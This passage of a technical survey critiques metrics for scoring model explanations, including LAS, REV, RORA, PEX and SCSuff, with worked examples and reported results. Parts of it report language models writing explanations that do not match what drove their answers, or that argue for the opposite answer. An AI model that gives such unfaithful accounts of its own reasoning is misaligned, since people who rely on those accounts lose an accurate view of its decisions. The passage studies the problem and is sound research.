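Zhu and Rudzicz report that free-text explanations containing more information about the input (relevance) contain slightly less about the label (informativeness). They report no such trade-off for highlights, and suggest that people who can only select words from the input have too little freedom to trade one kind of information for the other.

There is little evidence of a meaningful relationship between relevance and informativeness scores. With OpenAI embeddings, their Spearman correlation is −0.056 for free text, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in the rankings, and −0.059 for highlights. With 2,000 explanations, correlations this small can be statistically significant without mattering in practice.

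The best support for a trade-off between relevance and informativeness comes from Cohere, where the correlation between the two scores is −0.142 for free text and 0.044 for highlights. With RoBERTa, the correlation for free text is −0.050, but relevance averaged 0.000, so there was hardly any relevance to trade for informativeness.

### A common scale, but for what?

A common unit helps someone choose between highlights and free text for the same system, since there are few other ways to compare them. Both scores are also quick to compute, with most training runs taking under a minute. Zhu and Rudzicz expect the approach to extend to images, and they acknowledge that the kind of information in an explanation may matter as much as the amount.

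Their own comparison is hard to interpret, though. Highlights consist of words from the input, which gives them an advantage on relevance. People also chose the highlights, while ChatGPT wrote the free text, so a difference in scores could be due to who produced the explanation rather than its form.

A more basic problem is that the experiment scored explanations of why the dataset's labels are correct, not explanations of a model's predictions. Zhu and Rudzicz define Y as the output of the model being explained, but in the experiment Y is the correct label from the dataset.

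Replacing the dataset's labels with a model's predictions would be easy, but the scores still wouldn't test faithfulness. If the two film-review classifiers described earlier agreed on the label and explanation for every review, X, Y and E would be the same for both, and so would the relevance and informativeness scores. Distinguishing the classifiers would require an intervention.

### Normalised mutual information for highlights

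Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, apply mutual information to something a model actually did. They give a language model a question and a passage whose answer contradicts what the model says without the passage. In one example, the model's own answer is that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, while the passage says Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it used the passage. If it answers "Newport", Sun and colleagues count the answer as coming from memory. (The passage in this example also mentions Newport, so that inference isn't certain.)

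A good highlight should let a reader work out which source the model used. Sun and colleagues take the five highest importance scores that an explanation method gives to words in the passage, and calculate

normalised mutual information = I(Y; S) / H(Y),

where Y is the source and S is the list of five scores. The result is the share of the uncertainty about the source that the scores remove. Dividing by H(Y) shows how much was possible, which a figure in nats doesn't. On the same scale, Zhu and Rudzicz's informativeness scores of 0.208 and 0.0321 would be about 19% and 3%.

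The study covers four explanation methods, four datasets and five language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With one contradicting passage, Feature Ablation, which replaces each word in turn and records the effect, typically removed 19.8% of the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues' own method, MechLight, removed 16.5%. Integrated Gradients and a method based on attention weights removed only about 9%, although both did well on tests that delete or keep the highlighted words. When the model had to choose between two passages, MechLight removed 24.9% and Feature Ablation 17.9%.

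These percentages need a baseline. Sun and colleagues estimate the remaining uncertainty from the split between passage and memory among the five cases with the most similar importance scores, but a split among only five cases can be uneven by chance. If the two sources are equally common and the highlights reveal nothing, the split is 5–0 1/16 of the time, 4–1 5/16 of the time and 3–2 10/16 of the time. The entropies of these splits are 0, 0.500 and 0.673 nats, for a weighted average of 0.577. The actual uncertainty is 0.693 nats, so uninformative highlights would appear to remove 17% of it.

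That is about the same as MechLight's result with one passage and well above the 9% for the two weakest methods. The formula alone doesn't explain how a method could do worse than chance. Repeating the calculation with shuffled source labels would give the right baseline, but the paper doesn't report this.

Sun and colleagues recognise that their estimate can overfit, so they add a second measure. They train a small network on some of the cases, record how badly it predicts the next few, add those to the training data and continue. Chance patterns don't help the network predict cases it hasn't seen. The methods ranked similarly on both measures, which makes their order more believable than the percentages.

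Both measures use only the sizes of the importance scores, not the words they belong to, so a method could do well by giving high scores to the wrong words whenever the model used the passage. MechLight may also have an advantage because, for each case, it takes its highlights from the part of the model that most favours the answer given over the rival answer. Its selection therefore depends on whether the answer came from the passage or from memory, and this alone could make the scores reveal the source.

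## How can a score tell a reason from a restated answer?

Several scores are designed to separate real reasons from restatements such as "the review is positive", which reveal the output without explaining it. Most are based on simulatability, or how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. The observer can be a person, but researchers usually train a proxy model instead because people are slow and expensive.

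The simplest score is a difference in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the input and the explanation − accuracy with the input alone.

The subtraction removes credit for outputs that the proxy could have predicted from the input alone. Suppose a proxy reads 100 film reviews and correctly predicts the classifier's label for 80. With explanations such as "the reviewer praises the acting", it gets 93 right, a gain of 13 points. With explanations that give no reason, such as "it is positive because it is a positive review", it gets all 100 right, a gain of 20 points, which is the highest possible.

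In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say an explanation has label leakage if a proxy can predict the output from the explanation alone. By this test, about 85% of the human-written explanations in CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, leak the label, as do about 97% of those in e-SNLI. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself, because a good reason usually reveals the answer too.

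### Separating the explanations that leak

Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability (LAS) calculates the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then averages the two results:

LAS = ½ (average gain of leaking explanations + average gain of non-leaking explanations).

Suppose 900 explanations leak and raise the proxy's accuracy by 15 points, while the other 100 don't leak and lower it by 5. The plain average is 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 5 = 13 points, but LAS is (15 − 5)/2 = 5 points.

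Hase and colleagues used T5-Base as the proxy and trained it to predict the explained model's outputs. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that the proxy learned to use both. They compared human explanations with those from four systems, also built on T5. These are the proxy's accuracy with the explanation, in per cent, and the LAS in percentage points:

| Source of the explanation | Sentence pairs: accuracy | LAS | Common-sense questions: accuracy | LAS |
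|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 4.3 | 90.1 | 14.7 |
| Explains every possible answer, then chooses | 99.8 | 6.7 | 88.5 | 10.3 |
| Answers, then explains | 100.0 | 4.3 | 92.3 | −1.3 |
| Explains, then answers | 93.9 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 3.8 |
| Explains without seeing its own answer | 93.7 | −15.8 | 81.1 | −7.1 |

On the common-sense questions, explanations from the system that answers and then explains made its output easier to predict than any other explanations did, including human ones. But its LAS was below zero, so ranking by prediction accuracy alone would have put the wrong system first.

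LAS gives the leaking group less weight, but a serious gap remains because it can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones within that group. Once an explanation reveals the output by itself, a proxy given both the input and the explanation will almost always be right, so the gain in the leaking group is roughly the share of inputs that the proxy got wrong without the explanation. A bare restatement therefore gets the same gain as a good reason that also leaks. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

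Giving both groups equal weight also makes LAS depend heavily on the few cases in the smaller group. In the example with 1,000 explanations, one changed prediction in the small group moves LAS by 0.5 points, nine times as much as one in the large group. This probably contributes to the wide margins of error on the sentence pairs, where the highest score was 6.7 plus or minus 4.5.

Three of the researchers tested the proxy by playing its role for 600 explanations. They agreed with it about leakage in 78% of cases, but judged that 87 of the 214 explanations it classed as non-leaking did leak. Agreement on whether an explanation had helped was weaker, with a correlation of 0.29. The explanation corrected the proxy's prediction in 159 cases, but corrected the researcher's in only 50 of those, mostly because the researcher had already been right or was still wrong.

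Crowd workers' ratings didn't follow LAS either. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer. People who rate explanations may therefore reward what LAS tries to control for, which makes their ratings a poor way to check LAS.

### Which answer should the proxy predict?

In LAS, the proxy predicts the explained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In Rationale Quality (RQ), from *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020), the proxy predicts the dataset's correct label instead, and the score is not adjusted for leakage. The paper uses the correct label because its experiments added noise that often reduced the model's output to text with no recognisable prediction.

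Using the correct label changes what the score measures. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a positive review negative because the plot drags, and gives that as its explanation. With this explanation, the proxy changes its prediction from "positive" to "negative". The prediction now matches the classifier's, which counts in the explanation's favour under LAS, but RQ gives the explanation −1 because the correct label is "positive".

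Human explanations of the common-sense questions had an RQ of 21.3 points, compared with −6.2 for those a T5 model wrote for its own answers. The model answered only about 65% of the questions correctly, so it must often have been explaining wrong answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that either bad explanations or wrong predictions can lead to a low score.

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found a similar result with explanations that a model wrote from the question alone. These explanations lowered a second model's accuracy from 57.0% to 43.9%. The paper suggests that LAS might be a better measure, but the last row of the table above shows that explanations written without seeing the answer can also score badly on LAS.

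RQ is a reasonable score for explanations meant to help people find the right answer. It is a poor one for finding out why a model made a mistake. (*FRAME* (2022), which a later section covers, tests simulatability metrics themselves.)

### Subtracting what a restatement reveals

A more direct approach is to write out the restated answer and measure what the explanation adds to it. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) calls this restatement a vacuous rationale. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator.

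Let B be this vacuous explanation, E the explanation under test and Y the label. In information theory, what E adds to B is the conditional mutual information

I(Y; E | B) = I(Y; E, B) − I(Y; B).

REV estimates this with the conditional form of the V-information described earlier:

I_V(E → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | E, B).

Each H_V is again the uncertainty of the best permitted model. In practice, one evaluator learns to predict the label from B alone and a second learns to predict it from E and B together. The score for a single explanation e of label y is then

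REV = ln p(y | e, b) − ln p(y | b).

Suppose the vacuous explanation "the review is positive" leads the first evaluator to give "positive" a probability of 0.90. The second evaluator might respond to three explanations as follows:

| Explanation | Probability of "positive" | REV (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The review is a positive one | 0.90 | 0 |
| The acting is superb | 0.98 | +0.085 |
| The plot drags | 0.60 | −0.405 |

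The restatement adds nothing, so it scores zero. No explanation could score more than ln(1/0.90) = 0.105 here, because the evaluator already gave the answer a probability of 0.90 with the baseline. A score near zero can therefore mean that the explanation is empty or that the evaluator was already fairly sure of the answer.

REV works with any label, right or wrong, so a sensible-sounding explanation of a wrong prediction can get a positive score. An explanation with factual errors can too. When Chen and colleagues applied REV to the reasoning of GPT-3 and LaMDA, the average scores were close (0.92 and 0.99), although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%.

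### REV still needs human explanations

REV doesn't compare an explanation with a reference, so it can score a case that nobody has explained. But its evaluators need training data, and Chen and colleagues used human-written explanations paired with correct labels. For ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with more careful explanations than CoS-E's, the training set had 7,598 examples.

This is a serious limitation for the bank or hospital described at the start, which has no such collection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV depends on the quality of the human explanations. The evaluators may also learn the style of those explanations and work less well on good reasons written in a different style.

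### How REV performed

The first experiments used T5-Large as the evaluator and gave these average scores. In the second column, a model received the correct answer and had to explain it. In the last two columns, it had to give both the answer and the explanation.

| Dataset | Human explanation | Model explains correct answer | Model answers, then explains | Model explains, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
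| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz (cause-and-effect questions) | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

On CoS-E, the model's explanations of correct answers scored higher than the human ones, which is believable because many of the human ones are poor. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores on e-SNLI to a similar problem, since most of its explanations follow a template such as "A implies B", which is hardly more than a restatement.

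Chen and colleagues also scored vacuous explanations on ECQA. These scored low on REV but high on LAS and RQ. The low REV scores follow almost automatically from the metric's definition, since the explanation and the baseline are the same sentence. The high scores are more informative because they confirm that restatements can do well on LAS and RQ.

Crowd workers rated four explanations for each of 230 ECQA questions. They first decided whether the explanation supported the answer, then how much it added to the question and answer. REV ranked the four sources of explanations in the same order as the workers did, while LAS and RQ reversed the last two. REV's advantage is modest because it depends on the order of one pair of averages, and REV's averages for that pair differ by only 0.024.

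In a test on 250 explanations by GPT-3, LAS and RQ each gave more than half of the explanations a score of 0. These metrics can give a single explanation only −1, 0 or 1, and a 0 could mean that the proxy was right both times or wrong both times. REV uses probabilities, which give it a finer scale. Whether its score was above zero agreed with people's judgement of support 80% of the time.

### Finding the answer or finding the reason?

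The QuaRTz scores are suspiciously high. Each question has two possible answers, so if the baseline evaluator had been given both options and assigned each equal probability, explanations could have added at most 0.693 nats on average. Human-written explanations added 1.392. The baseline evaluator must therefore have done much worse than a coin toss, even though the vacuous explanation contains the answer.

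The likely reason is that the evaluators receive the vacuous explanation but not the question or the options. An evaluator has to infer from a sentence about keeping mushrooms in the refrigerator whether the answer is "refrigerator", "mushrooms" or something else. An explanation can therefore raise the score by showing which word is the answer. Many of the ECQA explanations that Chen and colleagues print begin with the answer and define it, as in "Monarchy is a form of government", so an evaluator trained on them could learn to rely on the opening words.

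Some individual scores fit this account. One question is what is likely to happen to someone who does housework all day, and the answer is "get tired". A model's explanation was only that this is likely to happen "if you are getting tired", yet it scored 1.36, well above the average of 0.794 for human explanations. The false statement that driveways are located in cars scored 0.43 as an explanation for "driveway", almost as much as the human explanation's 0.48. On average, though, irrelevant sentences containing the answer scored only 0.26, against 1.14 for human explanations of the same questions, so REV does depend on more than the position of the answer.

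*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that REV also gave a high score (0.436) to restating the question. This makes sense if the evaluator's task is to find the answer, because comparing the question with the vacuous explanation reveals which words the explanation adds. A human reader would already have had the question.

### Training an evaluator to ignore the leak

RORA gives both of its evaluators the question and tries to make them ignore words in the explanation that leak the answer. One of Jiang and colleagues' examples comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The explanation of why Chuck Norris could ride a horse is that he is a person and people can ride horses, followed by "The answer is True."

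RORA first looks for words in the explanations that leak the label. It trains a very simple classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone. The classifier can't follow an argument, so it relies on shortcuts, such as the word "True". RORA then uses Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, to measure how much each word contributed to the classifier's predictions. It averages each word's contributions over the dataset and flags the words whose average exceeds a threshold.

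Next, a language model rewrites the flagged words once for each possible label and leaves the rest alone. The Chuck Norris explanation now has two versions, one ending with "True" and the other with "False", and both keep the correct label, "True". Across the dataset, the last word therefore no longer indicates the label, while the facts about people and horses still do.

Blanking out the flagged words would be easier, but Jiang and colleagues found that models could exploit the gaps. For example, a blank between "could" and "ride" probably replaces "not".

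Finally, an evaluator trains on all the versions together. Its training includes a penalty from a technique called invariant risk minimisation, which applies when the evaluator could fit one version better by scaling its outputs up or down. The penalty pushes it towards evidence that works equally well in every version. A second evaluator learns to predict the label from the question alone. For the original, unedited explanation, the score is

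RORA = ln p(y | x, e) − ln p(y | x),

averaged over the test cases. The formula has no vacuous explanation in it, because a restatement should be worth nothing to an evaluator that ignores leaks.

### Does it work?

Jiang and colleagues tested the scores by adding leaks to human explanations and by replacing the explanations with restatements. Adding leaks should barely change a good score, and substituting restatements should bring it close to zero.

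| Dataset and explanation | RORA | REV | LAS | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA: human | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| Human + "The answer is …" | 0.119 | 0.145 | Undefined | 0.406 |
| Vacuous | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| "The answer is …" alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | Undefined | 0.406 |
| ECQA: human | 1.30 | 0.284 | 0.365 | 0.425 |
| Human + "The answer is …" | 1.33 | 0.271 | 0.373 | 0.432 |
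| Vacuous | 0.325 | 0.013 | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| "The answer is …" alone | 0.025 | −0.010 | 0.506 | 0.432 |

RORA is the only score that works on both datasets. LAS and RQ fail on StrategyQA and do little better on ECQA, where both score the bare answer above a human explanation. REV works well on ECQA but fails on StrategyQA. Jiang and colleagues attribute such failures to vacuous explanations that already settle the answer, which leaves REV little to measure.

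RORA doesn't remove leaks completely. On ECQA, vacuous explanations still scored 0.325, not far below the 0.398 for CoS-E's human explanations of similar questions.

They also compared explanations of StrategyQA's correct answers by four language models. Crowd workers rated them from −1 (doesn't support the answer) to 3 (adds enough information):

| Model | Human rating | RORA | RORA without leak protection | REV | RQ |
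|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 0.283 | 0.501 | −0.066 | 0.316 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.253 | 0.412 | −0.083 | 0.311 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.16 | 0.100 | 0.155 | −0.035 | 0.121 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.39 | 0.061 | 0.102 | −0.013 | 0.071 |

RORA ranks the models in the same order as people do, but so do RQ and the version of RORA without leak protection. This agreement therefore isn't evidence that the protection works. Protection does lower GPT-4's score by 44%, from 0.501 to 0.283, but it lowers the score for human explanations by only about 5%, from 0.121 to 0.115, so much of what made GPT-4's explanations predictive may have been leakage.

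For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with human ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is a clear improvement, but 0.36 is too low to rely on for judging a single explanation. Jiang and colleagues don't give the corresponding figure for RQ.

### What RORA needs, and where it could fail

RORA needs many explanations, but people don't have to write them. To score a language model's explanations, Jiang and colleagues had that model explain the training questions as well as the test questions, then trained the evaluator on the results. A company with no human explanations could do the same. It would still need a labelled dataset, and it would have to train a new evaluator for each source of explanations, so differences in scores between sources could partly reflect differences between evaluators.

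Users of RORA also have to choose how readily it flags words and how strong the penalty is. Scores were stable over a fairly wide range of settings, but a very strong penalty pushed every score towards zero.

RORA could have trouble with tasks where the reason itself predicts the label. In film reviews, "superb" is a strong sign of a positive label, so the simple classifier would probably rely on it as much as on "positive". RORA might then flag "superb", produce a version with "dreadful" in its place, and train the evaluator to ignore praise. This problem should be less likely on StrategyQA, where a fact such as "people can ride horses" doesn't indicate "True" or "False" without the question.

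### Novelty, relevance and usefulness

A simpler defence against restated answers is to delete the label words from the explanation. *Explanations explained* (Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues, 2025) does this in a procedure called GEISER. One language model explains the correct relation between two texts, software replaces the label and closely related words with "XXX", and a second model predicts the relation using the masked explanation as a hint. GEISER measures the explanation's usefulness by the second model's accuracy.

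They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters in both roles. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three models that read the hints:

| Hint | e-SNLI | StrategyQA | e-CARE (causes) | e-RTE-3-it (Italian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 57 | 50 | 47 |
| Human explanation | 61 | 64 | 59 | 50 |
| Explanation by Llama 3 | 64 | 69 | 75 | 66 |
| Explanation by Gemma | 83 | 65 | 68 | 58 |
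| Explanation by a DeepSeek-R1 model | 95 | 85 | 89 | 67 |

Machine explanations were more useful than human ones in every comparison, but that doesn't mean they gave better reasons. The models had the correct answer when they wrote, and deleting listed words can't remove every paraphrase of it. For example, "These two things cannot both be true" reveals a contradiction without using the word. A useful control would be to score a restatement of the answer with its label words deleted in the same way. If that also raised accuracy to 95%, the deletion would have failed to hide the answer.

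One result suggests that some explanations did reveal the answer. Zaninello and colleagues also asked for explanations of when the correct relation might *not* hold, which should have misled the second model. The DeepSeek model's explanations instead raised the second model's accuracy on e-SNLI from 50% to 60%. In a sample of such cases, the DeepSeek model had either refused to argue for the wrong label or reasoned for so long that the text ended before it reached the argument against the correct one.

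GEISER also compares usefulness with three measures of how an explanation relates to the two texts, based on the idea that a good explanation should be relevant to them but add something new. The measures are embedding similarity, the probability that the explanation and the first text together imply the second, and "causal strength", which is based on words that tend to be linked as cause and effect.

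Causal strength correlated most closely with accuracy, at 0.68, 0.62, 0.54 and 0.90 on the four datasets. The first figure seems to be an error, since the paper's averages give 0.88. Each correlation is based on only eight conditions, including one with no explanation, and would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Zaninello and colleagues concede that none of the measures separates novelty from relevance. An explanation could score well by being closely related to the texts without adding anything.

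### When the proxy can do the task itself

LAS, RQ, REV and RORA all date from a time when researchers trained small proxies for each task. Current language models can often do the task without training. This creates another problem, because an explanation may do little to help a proxy that can already solve the task.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this with four recent open models, including Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. The proxy first saw examples of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then had to predict the classifier's output on new texts without explanations, so no explanation could leak the answer for the text it explained.

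The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a proxy that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the proxies still scored above 70% on several datasets. To score that high, they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if they matched all of its correct predictions. They therefore seem to have made many of the same mistakes without any information about the classifier.

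Explanations added little to the proxies' scores. For a classifier that identified people's professions from short biographies, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another gave "professor" and "scholarship" as evidence against that label. The proxy's average score was 71.2% with either method's explanations. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the proxy did worse on its own. With the oldest of the four proxies, Llama-3.1-8B, the small benefit disappeared or reversed. These results are consistent with proxies relying mainly on what they already know, but Poché and colleagues don't claim that the proxies ignored the explanations.

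Explanations can still leak the class names when these are replaced with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on to make the proxy learn from the examples. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation method that just names the class, so that "Class_0" comes with the word "surgeon". It beat every real method because it revealed what the labels meant. They recommend including a dummy like this in every such comparison, testing more cases that the explained model got wrong, and using several proxies.

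Another option is counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps an observer, such as the proxy, predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question. For example, "It is positive because it is a positive review" doesn't help the observer predict what the model would answer if the reviewer had hated the acting.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used this test to compare language models' own explanations with sentences built from importance scores. Chain-of-thought explanations did best with either GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. The study covers only one dataset of questions about short passages, and it does not establish how closely the judges' predictions match those of people. The test also requires alterations that change the answer reasonably often. If most of them leave it the same, an observer can do well by repeating the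 original answer, which a restatement already provides.

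## Can the explained model's own probabilities score its explanation?

A proxy model's score shows what the proxy can learn from an explanation, which may differ from what the explained model does. Two recent methods compute a score by running the explained model again. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, add the explanation to the input and measure how much more strongly the model favours its answer. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, have the model write other inputs that would fit the explanation, then check whether it answers them the same way.

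### Weight of evidence

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability that it is wrong. Weight of evidence is the change in the logarithm of those odds when new evidence arrives. For an input x, an answer a and an explanation e, it is

W = ln [p(a | x, e) / p(not a | x, e)] − ln [p(a | x) / p(not a | x)].

Suppose an explanation raises a model's probability for its answer from 0.6 to 0.9. The odds rise from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the weight of evidence is ln 9 − ln 1.5 = ln 6 = 1.79 nats. The rise in the answer's probability contributes ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 of this, and the fall in the other answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.1 contributes ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. A negative weight means the explanation moved the model towards the other answer.

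By Bayes' rule, the same quantity equals ln [p(e | x, a) / p(e | x, not a)], which compares how likely the model is to write this explanation for its actual answer and for the opposite one. If the explanation is equally likely in both cases, its weight is zero. In one of Zhao and Daumé's examples, GPT-4 cited a hotel review's positive language as a sign that the review was genuine, and cited it again when told the review was fake.

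Zhao and Daumé don't use this second form in their experiments. The probability of a whole explanation is the product of its words' probabilities, which is hard to estimate well and depends on the explanation's length. Instead, they insert the explanation into the prompt after the review, under the heading "Analysis", and compare the model's odds with and without it. They call the result prediction-explanation consistency, or PEX.

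### Where "more than 62%" comes from

Zhao and Daumé tested how well three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters could detect fake reviews. They used 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon, half of them fake. Llama 2 and Mistral did little better than guessing at first, so the researchers trained the models on labelled reviews until the F1 scores reached about 94% on TripAdvisor and 93% on Amazon. They then gave each model example explanations written by GPT-4 and had it explain its own answers, usually with two or three reasons.

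They counted explanations scoring above 2 as consistent, a threshold taken from the statistician I. J. Good, and those scoring below 0 as inconsistent. 85.6% of Mistral's explanations were inconsistent, as were 75.4% of Llama 2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's. The headline figure of "more than 62%" is the lowest of these, rounded up. The threshold of 2 is strict because, with natural logarithms, the odds must rise more than sevenfold to exceed it. The explanation in the example above would score just below it. The threshold doesn't affect the headline figure, which counts only scores below 0.

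Some of these explanations seem to argue for the wrong answer. Mistral judged one hotel review genuine and cited the reviewer's mention of another hotel as a reason, but such mentions often go with a prediction of "fake". GPT-4's example in the prompt gave the same reason for calling a review genuine, so Mistral may have copied it.

But the figures probably overstate the problem, at least for Mistral. Zhao and Daumé also sampled up to 80 explanations for each training review, and even Mistral's highest-scoring explanations averaged −2.1 on TripAdvisor and −2.8 on Amazon. It is more likely that any added analysis made Mistral less confident, because its training prompts hadn't contained one, than that 80 attempts rarely produced an explanation supporting the answer. If the probability of the model's answer falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the PEX is −2.31, although the model is still almost certain.

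*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, notes that even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model less accurate. It argues that faithfulness tests should measure prompt sensitivity separately. An easy control for PEX would be to replace the explanation with an irrelevant sentence and subtract that sentence's score from the explanation's, but Zhao and Daumé don't report one.

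They did compute PEX with three wordings of the prompt, but their description of the scores as relatively robust is too generous. For Mistral, the Kendall correlation between the scores from two of the wordings ranged from 0.21 to 0.33. Ignoring ties, the two wordings put a pair of explanations in the same order only 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Training a model to be consistent

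Zhao and Daumé next used PEX to improve the explanations through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely. They ranked the sampled explanations for each review by PEX and paired some from the top 10% with some from the bottom 10% (5% for Amazon).

Average PEX rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points. Zhao and Daumé also report the gains as 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages mean little for a score that can be zero or negative. Mistral's average on TripAdvisor stayed below zero even after training.

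Since the models were trained to raise PEX, higher PEX shows only that the training worked. A separate test used a student model, which learned to imitate the explained model from 10 or 20 of its predictions with explanations. The student then predicted the explained model's answers to new reviews without seeing any explanations, so none could leak the answer. These are its F1 scores, averaged over the two training sizes:

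| Explained model and dataset | No explanations | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TripAdvisor | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama 2, TripAdvisor | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5, TripAdvisor | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, Amazon | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2, Amazon | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5, Amazon | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

DPO helped in all six comparisons, which is better evidence than the rise in PEX. The largest gain, 9.7 points for Yi-1.5 on Amazon, is uncertain because it came mostly from students with 10 examples. Their average rose from 68.0 to 81.9, with margins of error of 11.8 and 8.1 points. With 20 examples, the gain was 5.5 points. The test also evaluates a whole set of explanations, so it can't identify which ones are faithful.

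### Why consistency doesn't establish faithfulness

An explanation that supports an answer and its opposite equally well doesn't explain why the model chose one over the other. Zhao and Daumé therefore treat consistency as a requirement for faithfulness. Wiegreffe and colleagues likewise describe an association between a model's labels and its explanations as necessary.

Meeting the requirement doesn't show that a model used the stated reason, because PEX measures how the model responds once that reason is pointed out. The two film-review classifiers from earlier both answer "positive", one because of the acting and the other because the reviewer would watch the film again. If both were language models, telling them that the reviewer praises the acting could make both more confident, even though the second had ignored the acting when it read the review.

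PEX also rewards restating the answer. "The review is positive" would probably raise the odds of "positive" more than any real reason would, and unlike REV and RORA, PEX has no safeguard against this. Preference training could therefore teach a model to write explanations that reveal the answer, even though these would do little to help Zhao and Daumé's student model on new reviews.

Requiring a positive PEX could also reject faithful explanations, because the model has already read the review when it receives the explanation. If praise of the acting decided its answer, being told about the praise may add nothing, and a faithful explanation would score zero. The original form of the measure, which compares the probability of the explanation under each answer, doesn't have this problem. The two forms are equal only if the probabilities are consistent with Bayes' rule, which isn't guaranteed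 when a language model answers differently worded prompts.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* checks more directly whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input. Its score, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. If the answer depended mainly on the wish to watch the film again and the explanation depended mainly on the acting, the score should be low. Nguyen and colleagues object that such tests don't assess the text of the explanation. For example, "the reviewer hates the acting" could depend on the right sentence and still be false.

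### Sufficiency for explanations in ordinary sentences

The sufficiency tests for highlights keep the highlighted words fixed and vary the rest of the input, so they can't be applied to free-text explanations.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) offers a partial solution. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, says the paper's test identifies other inputs based on their explanations and checks whether the outcomes are consistent. The more different explanations a method can give, the more inputs are needed to estimate its overall score, and with too many, faithfulness can be impossible to verify. Free text is an extreme case because two explanations are rarely identical.

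Nguyen and colleagues widen the definition from inputs that share the selected words to inputs that could have the same explanation. An explanation e of an input x is then sufficient if

p(y | x) = Σ p(x′ | e) p(y | x′).

The left side is the model's probability for each output y on the original input. The right side is the model's average probability for y over alternative inputs x′, weighted by how likely each input is given the explanation.

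In the film example, the model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.92 for the full review, and the explanation is "the reviewer praises the acting". Four of the versions tested earlier contain the praise, with probabilities of 0.92, 0.86, 0.97 and 0.94. If these are the only alternatives and all are equally likely, the average is 0.92 and the explanation is sufficient.

Other reviews fit the explanation too, such as "The acting is superb, but nothing else in this film works." Suppose the model gives such reviews a probability of 0.15, and they make up 40% of reviews that praise the acting. The average falls to 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.61, so the explanation is no longer sufficient, even though neither it nor the model has changed.

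Nguyen and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the model's output varies among the inputs that fit an explanation. As in the film example, the explanation looks sufficient if the distribution gives more weight to inputs with the original output, but not if it gives more weight to the others.

The choice of distribution matters. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a model flags a card payment because the amount is high and the location is far from the cardholder's home. Those two facts might explain every such alert among customers who never travel. But if the customers travel often, the model might approve many payments that fit the same description, so the explanation would leave out whatever made this one suspicious.

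### How SCSuff works

There is no obvious distribution for free-text explanations, so Nguyen and colleagues let the explained model supply one. They call the goal self-consistent sufficiency and the score SCSuff. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers the original input.
2. It explains its answer.
3. It receives the explanation and writes alternative inputs that fit it.
4. It answers each alternative, using the same task prompt as before.
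5. The researchers compare the new outputs with the original output.

For the film review, the model would have to write other reviews that praise the acting. If it wrote only enthusiastic ones, nearly all would be classified as positive. If it also wrote reviews that praise the acting but criticize the script, some would be classified as negative, and the explanation would score worse.

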